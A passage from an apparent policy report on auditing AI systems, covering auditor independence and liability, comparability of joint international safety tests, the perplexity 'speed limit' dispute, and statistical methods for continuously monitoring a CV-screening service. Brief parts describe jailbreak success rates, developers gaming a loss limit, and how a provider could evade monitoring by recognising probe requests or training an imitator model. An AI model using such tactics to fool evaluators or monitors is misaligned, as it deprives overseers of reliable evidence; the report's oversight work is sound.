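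Accreditation for deeper audits should also cover the auditor's own security. METR reported two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a login key for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An auditor with access to a leading developer's model parameters would be a far more attractive target.

### Pooling the fees and assigning the auditors

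The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by two authors at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. It recommends a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. The government would oversee the audit firms directly.

The vendor would then pay the clearinghouse and learn afterwards which firm would do the audit. Gujarat could set a flat fee because its audits were alike. AI audits range from a few days of CV tests to years of inspection, so the clearinghouse would have to set a price for each level of assurance. It would also need to exclude auditors who do other business with the company. If only six firms could audit a frontier developer, and two sold it services while another lacked expertise in biology, the clearinghouse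 would have three firms left to choose from at random.

The larger weakness is that companies could choose whether to take part, whereas plants in Gujarat had no say over entering the new system. Under an opt-in scheme, careful developers would pay for strict audits while the others kept their chosen auditors. A government could fix this by requiring assigned auditors for registration or for public contracts, although requiring them for registration would probably need a new law.

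The proposal relies on accredited private auditors partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies. This reasoning also counts against the clearinghouse, because an administration that could pressure an agency's own inspectors could presumably pressure the office that assigns the auditors.

### A standards board or a self-regulatory body

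Someone also has to define a competent audit and keep that definition current. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, the paper that warned of safety-washing, argues that publishing more standards could be harmful because they would contradict one another and go out of date. It proposes a standing board to develop audit methods and revise them as the technology changes.

The United States adopted a related model for financial auditing after Enron. A 2002 law placed the auditors of listed companies under a nonprofit board that decides who may audit them, investigates misconduct and sets fines. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former heads of the US securities regulator also supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but this was not adopted. Companies still chose and paid their auditors, so a board of this kind can punish bad work but does not remove the incentive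 for it.

US brokers have a self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It writes rules, tests people before they may sell securities, inspects its members and fines them. Its members fund it, and the government's securities regulator supervises it. A similar body for AI could hire specialists at market salaries and update its rules faster than a legislature. The White House accord is also called "self-policing" but has little in common with FINRA, since no company has to join and no regulator supervises the signatories' meetings.

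The model would also be harder to run in AI. FINRA has thousands of member firms, most of them too small to dominate it. A body for frontier developers might get most of its income from half a dozen companies, any of which could threaten to leave unless membership was compulsory. FINRA's model looks better suited to supervising the auditors, if there were enough of them.

### How many qualified auditors exist

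Nobody has a reliable count of qualified AI auditors, partly because there is no agreed qualification. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, writes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Developers have an interest in that conclusion, but evaluators' accounts are consistent with it. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR stated that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its recent reviews of Anthropic come closer to an audit, but METR is still one of the few organisations that have done such work.

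At a rough guess, 10 to 20 organisations worldwide can examine a frontier developer in depth, and each has 5 to 20 people able to do the work, for a total of 50 to 400 people. Giving each of the accord's six signatories a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, would take 36 people, which seems manageable. Two independent teams of six at each of 20 developers worldwide would take 240, which could exhaust the supply. Random assignment would require spare auditors on top of that.

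The shortage is less severe for ordinary systems. Anyone with sound training in statistics could run the age test on the CV-screening service, and accounting firms already know how to examine records and controls. The main professional body of American accountants and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, recently announced a joint service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. Desai, who describes the service, argues that neither accountants nor technical testers are automatically qualified to assess a whole system. California's register will provide one of the first public counts of auditors, but it will include people who have never examined a frontier model.

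### Auditor liability

An auditor who can be sued has a further reason to be careful. The vendor could sue for breach of contract if its auditor carried out the age test badly, but the vendor is least likely to complain about an overly favourable result. The employers who bought the service and the applicants it rejected have a reason to complain, but they have no contract with the auditor.

Courts have long hesitated to let outsiders who rely on an audit sue the auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had negligently approved a company's false accounts were not liable for negligence to a lender who had relied on those accounts. The court feared unlimited claims from an unlimited number of people. Legislators can allow such claims, as the US Congress did in the Securities Act of 1933. The Act made accountants liable to investors for false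 statements they had certified in a company's share offering, unless the accountants could show that they had investigated properly.

A law on AI audits could take a similar approach, with a cap on damages for honest mistakes, no cap for fraud, and compulsory insurance. Without a cap, one lawsuit could bankrupt a small nonprofit, and the only auditors left might be large consulting firms, which are the most likely to have other dealings with the companies they audit. If the cap is too low, auditors can treat damages as an ordinary cost.

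Liability works best when the audit opinion is precise. A court can establish whether a named version of the screening service met the 2-point limit on a given date, and whether a competent auditor would have noticed a failure. It would struggle to judge an opinion that catastrophic risk is "low", because a catastrophe can happen even when the auditor was right. Auditors who fear lawsuits may also use vague wording and narrow the scope of their audits. No auditor or insurer could pay for a catastrophe, so for the gravest risks the threat of losing a licence would have to deter bad work before any harm occurred.

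## Making test results comparable between countries

Two competent, impartial auditors can publish different scores for the same model. Suppose authorities in the vendor's country and the employers' country each hire an auditor to test how accurately the language model behind the CV-screening service reads a CV. Each auditor writes 200 questions, such as how many years an applicant spent in one job. The model answers 164 correctly (82 per cent) in the vendor's country and 152 (76 per cent) in the employers' country. If both countries require 80 per cent, the model passes only in the vendor's country.

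### When a gap may be chance

Each auditor's 200 questions are a sample of all those the auditor could have written, so the score depends partly on luck. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary between samples. For a score *p* on *n* questions it is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), which gives 2.7 percentage points for the score of 82 per cent and 3.0 for the score of 76 per cent. The standard error of the difference is √(2.7² + 3.0²), or about 4.1 points, so the gap of 6 points is only about 1.5 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both tests, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in seven.

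If the auditors wrote more questions, they would need about 720 each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of 6 points. Using the same 200 questions would be cheaper. Suppose they do this, and the model answers 148 correctly for both auditors, 16 only in the vendor's country and 4 only in the employers' country. The scores are still 82 and 76 per cent, but the standard error, calculated as in the age test, falls to 2.2 points. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, so the auditors probably ran the test differently.

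### How the set-up changes the score

One auditor may have asked only for a number, while the other asked the model to work through the dates first. One auditor may have given the model a calculator when the other did not. The company may have updated the model between the two tests. The auditors may also have chosen a different *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, or a different limit on how much text the model may produce per task.

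The number of attempts can matter more than any of these. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97 per cent. An auditor could accurately report either figure. The lower one is what an employer can expect from a single use, while the higher one reflects the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

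A test answer that gives a number of years is either right or wrong, but graders must use judgement to decide whether a model's reply to a would-be fraudster was too helpful. Auditors often give this work to another language model because human graders are slow and expensive.

### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes have tried to measure these effects by testing the same models together. Their network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has published three joint exercises.

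| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore led | Llama 3.1 405B | school mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | several |
| February 2025 | Singapore led; Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, intellectual property and ways round safeguards | ten |
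| July 2025 (published) | the same nine; Singapore and the UK led | anonymous: two for leaks and fraud, two for hacking | about 1,500 tasks on leaks and fraud; two public sets of hacking tasks | nine, for leaks and fraud |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called the 2024 exercise a "proof-of-concept". The institutes used two testing programs, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. In its summary, South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, concluded that testing in several languages was feasible and that the institutes needed to agree on methods. The summary also lists Japan among the leaders.

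The February 2025 exercise showed that test results depend on both the language and the grader. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests in every language and institutes with native speakers checked the answers. On average, these graders judged 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. The safeguards against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's rules, were weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Privacy results, however, were worse in English than in other languages, so an auditor who tested only in English would have overrated some safeguards and underrated others.

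A third language model also graded the answers, and its grades differed from the human graders' in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Usually the tested model had begun with a warning and then given the harmful information. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what the sample needed and recommended legal advice. The grading model rated the answer acceptable because of the warning, while the human grader thought the detail encouraged the user. If all the Japanese disagreements went in the same direction, two auditors' results could differ by almost 19 percentage points because one used human graders and the other used a model.

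The human marks were not a perfect standard either. Most languages had few graders, and some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The institutes also did not repeat the tests in most languages. Even so, Vij and colleagues report that over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers rather than the graders' subjectivity.

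The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are harder to compare because an auditor must judge a whole series of actions. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two grading models' verdicts differed from those of human graders about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. The two models tested as agents had best pass rates in any language of about 57 and 35 per cent, while some pass rates in the earlier exercise reached about 99 per cent. This may mean that agents are less safe than chatbots, but the models and topics had also changed, so the institutes treated the comparison as only suggestive.

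For the hacking tasks, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia started from the same settings and then varied them. One model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the other's hardly changed. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and removing a single tool or changing a single prompt made little difference. These negative results are useful, but the teams tested only two models and a few variations, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. More capable models might also make better use of a higher token limit.

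Software faults were a larger problem. The models ran into bugs in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks and runs into bugs on 20 of the 50 it fails. Its score is 50 per cent if auditors count every failure, or 62.5 per cent (50 out of 80) if they drop the 20 faulty tasks. If the model would have solved all 20 on a working computer, its true score is 70 per cent. Auditors could report quite different results from the same logs if they have not agreed beforehand how to treat such tasks.

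The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide. The guide covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, keep them comparable, bring out a model's full ability and record the results, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

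The guide from the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES (2026), covers automated evaluations that use existing tests, mostly of capability. A language model often scores such evaluations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). The disagreements over grading in 2025 are a reason for caution, but they matter less for capability tests whose questions have definite answers. The guide would help the two auditors who asked about years of employment more than an auditor checking whether a hiring service is fair.

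Participation is also incomplete. The United States helped to lead the first exercise but does not appear among the participants in the other two, and China does not belong to the network. NIST, the American standards institute, published its own draft on automated tests in 2026, and the network's guide is meant to complement that draft. NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

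### What to fix in common and what to leave to local law

A common protocol could divide the work like this:

| Part of the test | The protocol fixes | Each country decides |
|---|---|---|
| Product | how to identify the version of the model and its instructions | which products need a test |
| Questions | a shared core and rules for adapting it | extra questions on local law and culture |
| Running the test | prompts, settings, tools, text limit, number of attempts | nothing |
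| Marking | written criteria; people re-mark a sample of machine-graded answers | what counts as unlawful |
| Report | raw counts, margin of error, tasks left out and why | the pass mark and the penalty for failing |

Testing every model with identical settings can be unfair, because a temperature that suits one model may worsen another's results. The institutes recommended a quick trial to find good settings for each model before the full test. The protocol could therefore require two results, one with standard settings and one after a fixed amount of effort to get the model's best performance. The first would show whether two laboratories can reproduce each other's work, and the second would give a better idea of what a determined user could achieve.

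Tests also cannot be translated mechanically. In the February 2025 exercise, Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese answers as they would apply to immigrants from Hong Kong living in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Vij and colleagues note that this copyright had expired under Canadian law on 1 January 2016, so helping with the request was not an infringement. Counting such an answer as a failure would have made the score comparable with other countries' scores but incorrect for Canada.

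Discrimination law raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the first age test of the screening service, the younger applicant made the interview list in 21.4 per cent of the pairs and the older one in 17.1 per cent. The service would fail in a country that allows a gap of at most 2 percentage points, but pass in one that requires the older group's rate to be at least 75 per cent of the younger group's, because 17.1 ÷ 21.4 is 80 per cent. A third country might not prohibit age discrimination but forbid discrimination by caste, which the auditor never tested.

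These countries can all use the audit without adopting one another's laws. Their authorities need the raw counts, so that each can reach its own verdict, and a method for changing one detail of a CV at a time. The details must suit each country, because a surname that reveals an applicant's religion to recruiters in one country may mean nothing to recruiters in another.

### Sharing questions without leaking them

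Auditors can compare results more precisely if they use the same questions, but each additional laboratory that holds the questions is another place they could leak from. Developers could then train on the leaked questions, either deliberately or by accident when collecting data from the web, which would raise scores without improving the models. Canada's institute addresses part of this problem in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry ministry (ISED). It recommends openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but, according to UK AISI's summary, would withhold material such as questions about biological weapons.

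An institute could keep its test questions in-house and test models on its own computers. If ten institutes each wrote 100 questions, they could test a model on all 1,000, and a leak at one institute would expose only a tenth of them. Each institute could publish a hash of its question file before the test, so that others could detect if it later swapped hard questions for easy ones.

This works best for open-weight models, which an institute can download. A rented model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can see every question the auditor sends. A contract could forbid the developer from storing the questions, but an auditor would have trouble checking compliance. A secure computing environment, like the one Anthropic and the UK institute tried on small systems, would protect the questions better if it could handle the largest models.

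Since some questions will leak anyway, the institutes should replace them regularly and look for signs of a leak. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on 200 old questions and 78 per cent on 200 new ones. The gap is about 3.3 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The new questions might be harder, so the institutes should also try both sets on an older model whose training ended before anyone wrote either set. If the older model does equally well on both, a leak is the likely explanation. The institutes could then publish the old questions so that outsiders could judge how good the test was.

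### The dispute over perplexity

Comparing models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, would avoid much of this trouble because it needs no graders, tools or carefully worded prompts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers do this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

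At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually followed probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprise for these tokens is 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits. Researchers call this average the *loss*, or log-perplexity. The perplexity is 2², or 4, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower loss or perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

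Perplexity has an advantage over the computing thresholds that some registry proposals use, because it also falls when developers find better training methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A regulator who counted only computing operations would miss whatever part of that acceleration came from better methods.

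Comparing models from different companies is difficult, partly because the models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500 bits. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 4. If the other divides it into 200 tokens, its loss is 2.5 bits per token and its perplexity is about 5.7. Measuring loss in bits per character solves this problem, since both models then score 0.5.

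The choice of text is a further obstacle. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises both problems and adds that OpenAI acknowledges using a small sample. Anthropic has since published its own curve. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company used its own data and units. An international institute could remove this obstacle by commissioning text that no model has seen. It would need access to the models' probabilities, which ordinary chatbot customers do not get.

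Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity describes a model after *pretraining*, when it has learned to predict large amounts of text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this leaves out the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

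A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives an even stronger counterexample from Kaplan's reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that developers could easily evade the limit by adjusting their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

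The figures for OpenAI's models make the first objection hard to answer if perplexity is the only limit. But Pachocki proposed using it together with other measurements, as Kaplan acknowledges, so the two scientists disagree less than the headlines suggest. Kaplan would add measurements of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The larger gap in OpenAI's proposal is practical. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

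Even a comparable perplexity score would not measure risk, because it averages over a large amount of mostly harmless text. If one token in a thousand comes from virology and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 bits to 1, this large improvement in a dangerous field lowers the overall loss by only 0.001 bits. The score also doesn't reflect what a developer does with the model afterwards. Two companies could start from the same pretrained model, and only one might train it to refuse help with weapons.

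Perplexity therefore makes more sense as a trigger than as a pass mark. After a sudden fall in perplexity, a developer could be required to register the new model or have it audited before anyone uses it. A model with high perplexity should always be tested too, because reinforcement learning may have made it much more capable. Kaplan's additional measures track the risks that matter more closely, but their results also depend on prompts, tools and auditors' effort, so countries could compare them only after agreeing on how to run the tests.

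## Checking a system continuously while it is in use

A test result describes one version of a system on one day, even if every country accepts it. *Continuous auditing* means checking a system repeatedly or automatically while people are using it, to detect when the original result no longer applies.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether an audit result still holds after that long. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models, each from a different provider, decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university in the pitch. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service through which Facchini had used it. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available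 under the same name. When Facchini sent it the same prompts again, it still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about a fifth smaller than in 2025.

The replacement models also favoured elite founders, but by different amounts from their predecessors. Facchini therefore recommends auditing whole classes of models and repeating an audit whenever a provider changes the model. Auditing whole classes would help the auditor of the CV-screening service only a little. If most leading models mark down older applicants, the auditor knows to check for this, but must still test the new model to learn whether the gap is 1 percentage point or 4.

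The evidence that a model can change while its name stays the same is weaker, because it comes from one model, and Facchini's 2025 records do not show which version the provider reported using. Still, the vendor cannot count on a warning, since providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes and gave less than they had promised in both cases Facchini could check.

The vendor's instructions and tools can change too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

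People also adapt to a system's outputs and find new uses for it, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out. If applicants learn that the screening service ranks applications with certain phrases higher, they will all use those phrases, and the ranking will get worse even though nobody has changed the software.

### From a baseline to a fuller audit

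Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and incidents when they happen. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as a model's answers. *R-BED* (2026), an untested proposal, divides the work in a similar way and adds scheduled challenges. An auditor could, for instance, plant a fault to test whether it triggers an alert.

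For the screening service, the first step is a baseline. Suppose the auditor submits 300 test CVs from invented applicants who meet every requirement of the job, and the service rejects none of them. From then on, the auditor follows several signals:

| Signal | How often | What sets off the alarm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice from the vendor | before each change | a new model, instruction or tool | repeat the baseline tests |
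| Check of the rented model | hourly | answers that depart from their usual pattern | ask the model company what changed; repeat the baseline tests |
| New test CVs | 100 a day | strong evidence that wrongful rejections have become more common | run a second batch |
| Real applications | 50 a week, chosen at random | reviewers find more wrongful rejections than before | read the logs |
| Incident reports | as they arrive | one credible report of serious harm | save the logs and investigate |

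If the first response confirms the problem, a fuller audit follows, and its results become the new baseline. Meanwhile the registry record, which already names the audited version, could show the audit as "under review". Brundage and colleagues call this live certification. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in a model should trigger a new audit.

Several signals also help to locate a fault. If the service treats test CVs as it always has but rejects qualified real applicants more often, the likely cause is a change in who applies or in how employers use the service.

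### What 300 clean tests establish

A service that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of qualified applicants would pass all 300 tests only 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>), so if it passes them all, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. The tests must be independent, because 300 copies of one CV under different names would count for little more than a single test.

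If the auditor then runs an ordinary significance test every evening, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, as *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains. Suppose the test raises an alarm whenever chance alone would produce such a bad day less than 5 per cent of the time. If each evening's chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent and the days are independent, a false alarm becomes more likely than not within 14 days, and a year brings about 18 of them.

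Companies often do something similar by retesting a moving window of recent results after each new result. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried this on data streams in which nothing had changed and got false alarms on 75 per cent of them.

### A test that can be read after every result

The *sequential likelihood-ratio test* avoids this problem. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the failure rate has risen from 1 to 2 per cent. After every test CV, the auditor's software calculates

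ratio = (probability of all the results so far if the rate is 2 per cent) ÷ (probability of the same results if it is 1 per cent).

The ratio starts at 1. A failure is twice as likely at 2 per cent as at 1 per cent, so each failure doubles the ratio. A success is slightly less likely, so each success multiplies it by 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.99. After *n* tests with *k* failures, the ratio is 2<sup>*k*</sup> × (0.98 ÷ 0.99)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>. The auditor sounds the alarm when it reaches 20. If exactly 2 per cent of the tests fail, it develops like this:

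| Tests so far | Failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 700 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 800 | 16 | 22.9 |

The threshold of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5 per cent, however long the auditor goes on. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) explains the reason in terms of gambling. Suppose the failure rate is still 1 per cent. The next test then multiplies the ratio, on average, by

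0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 ÷ 0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.

The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. No rule for when to quit can raise the gambler's average outcome above $1. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20, which happens with probability *q*. The average outcome is then at least 20*q* dollars, and since it cannot exceed $1, *q* is at most 1/20, or 5 per cent. The mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939. If the true failure rate is below 1 per cent, the game is unfavourable to the gambler and false alarms are even rarer.

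The same arithmetic gives the time it takes to raise an alarm. When the true rate is 2 per cent, the natural logarithm of the ratio grows on average by 0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99), or 0.003914, per test. The alarm is raised when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or 2.996, which takes about 765 tests (2.996 ÷ 0.003914). At 100 tests a day, that is just under eight days.

The real average is nearer 830, because the failure that sets off the alarm doubles the ratio and usually takes it past 20. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) notes that such jumps also make the test stricter than necessary, so the true false-alarm rate is somewhat below 5 per cent. An auditor who wants at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm can wait for a ratio of 100, which takes about 1,180 tests by the simple calculation.

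The statistician Abraham Wald introduced this family of tests in 1945. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) recounts that Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved three years later that Wald's original version needs the fewest observations on average for given error rates. The original can stop with either verdict, while the monitoring version can only raise an alarm or continue, which suits a service that keeps running.

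### Changes that come late or affect one group

The figure of 765 assumes that the failure rate has already doubled when the test begins. If the rate instead stays at 1 per cent for the first ten weeks, or 7,000 tests, the many successes will typically shrink the ratio to less than a billionth. If the rate then doubles, the ratio must first climb back, so the alarm takes about 6,350 further tests, or nine weeks, instead of just over one week.

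The auditor therefore needs to restart the test. One simple method is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test then reacts quickly, but it no longer has the 5 per cent guarantee, because a false alarm becomes certain if monitoring goes on long enough.

Farran keeps the guarantee by running a statistical test from every possible starting point and dividing the permitted 5 per cent among them. In a simpler weekly version, the test that starts in week *w* gets a share of 1 ÷ (*w* × (*w* + 1)). The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and never add up to more than 1. A smaller share means a higher threshold, so the statistical test that starts in week 11 must reach 20 × 11 × 12, or 2,640. This takes about 2,000 tests of the system at a failure rate of 2 per cent, so the alarm comes after about three weeks instead of nine. When the vendor announces a change, the auditor can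 do better by repeating the baseline and starting again.

The auditor must also choose a sensible alternative rate to test against. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example in which a badly chosen alternative leaves the test powerless. The same can happen here if the auditor compares 1 per cent with 5 per cent and the true rate is 2 per cent. The ratio then tends to shrink, because 2 per cent is closer to 1 than to 5, and the service could reject twice as many qualified people without ever setting off the alarm. Averaging the ratios for several alternatives, such as 1.5, 2 and 5 per cent, reduces this danger and keeps the guarantee.

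An overall average can hide a fault that affects one group. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell slightly in one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics missed the drop, but separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same budget. So the auditor of the screening service should monitor nursing and warehouse jobs separately. With ten types of job, each monitor would need a ratio of 200 to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

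### Alarms with other causes

The guarantee holds only if the test's assumptions are met, and real data often violate them. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that detectors of this general kind, run on real streams of forecasts, sounded the alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tried. Invented CVs are less likely to cause this problem because the auditor controls how they vary, whereas real applications change with the seasons, for example when graduates start looking for work. The auditor should therefore try out the alarm on a period without known problems before relying on it. It also makes sense to respond to an alarm first with a small step, such as a second batch of tests, since suspending a healthy service would harm both the vendor and its customers.

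The grader may also have changed. If a language model decides whether each rejection was justified, and its developer updates it, the screening service can appear to get worse when it has not. Li's solution is to have the grading model regularly re-mark some examples from a fixed set that people have already graded. The screening service does not affect these examples, so any change in their marks comes from the grader.

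Li tested this on two real changes. When a newer model replaced the grader without notice, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When the grader received stricter instructions, which did make the monitored product look worse, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

### Detecting that a provider has changed the model

The vendor rents its language model, so it would like to know about a replacement before the change harms applicants. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes a provider might make to a model already in service, such as further training, compression to save money or new hidden instructions. An outsider could detect these by running a large set of test questions every day, but this is expensive. One public project that did so for five models stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

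Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes to a model. Their software sends the model a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply. Some providers also return the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. Any change to a model tends to shift these probabilities a little, even for an input as uninformative as "x". They also fluctuate slightly between requests, so the software compares their averages over two adjacent 24-hour periods and reports a change when the difference is far larger than usual. In trials on small open-weight models, the method detected smaller changes than two established alternatives did. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for the alternatives.

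The researchers then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of them. Two of the companies they asked declined to give details, and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, but it is good enough for an alarm if the first response is to repeat the baseline tests.

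They found no changes at OpenAI in 2025, although Facchini found that GPT-4.1 behaved differently in September 2026. The change may have come later, or it may not show up in the first token.

The method's main limitation is that it needs the probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the services on a large marketplace for models returned. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs only the text of the answers. It is meant to detect a subtler trick, in which a provider sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model but charges for the better one. The test scores each answer by how likely the advertised model would have been to write it. One check takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in fees. But the auditor must run the advertised model to score the answers, so an outsider can use this test only for open-weight models.

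A provider determined to cheat could defeat some of these checks. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), which examines companies that resell access to models, mentions a technique for training a weaker model to imitate the telltale answers of a stronger one. Chauvin and colleagues add that a provider could recognise the monitoring requests and use the original model only for those. They think the damage to its reputation if caught would outweigh the benefit, which is plausible for a large company but less so for an obscure reseller. A provider willing to cooperate could offer stronger evidence, such as a record signed by the chip showing which software it is running.

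### Incident reports for rare harms

Testing is impractical for very rare failures. Suppose the service confuses two people once in 100,000 applications and wrongly tells an employer that an applicant has a criminal record. The auditor would need 300,000 tests without this error to show that the rate was no higher. Detecting that the rate had doubled would take about 775,000 tests, or more than 21 years at 700 tests a week.

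But if the service handles two million applications a year, this mistake affects about 20 people in that time. Even if only one in ten complains, the first report should arrive after about six months on average. It would also direct investigators to a particular log, which may reveal the cause at once.

Incident reports, by contrast, can miss common harms that victims don't notice. An applicant who loses an interview because of a small age bias sees only an ordinary rejection, so there may be no complaint however many people are affected. Tests are good at finding such harms, while reports are good at finding rare ones that are obvious to the victim. Both could miss a harm that is rare and hard to notice.

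The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*). The provider has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and must then investigate.

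The provider must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This matters for software that changes every week, because a well-meant repair can destroy the evidence.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. One fault in a rented model could therefore lead both its developer and the vendors that use it to file reports. The authorities would need shared identifiers to recognise that these reports have the same cause.

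### Monitoring by law and retesting by contract

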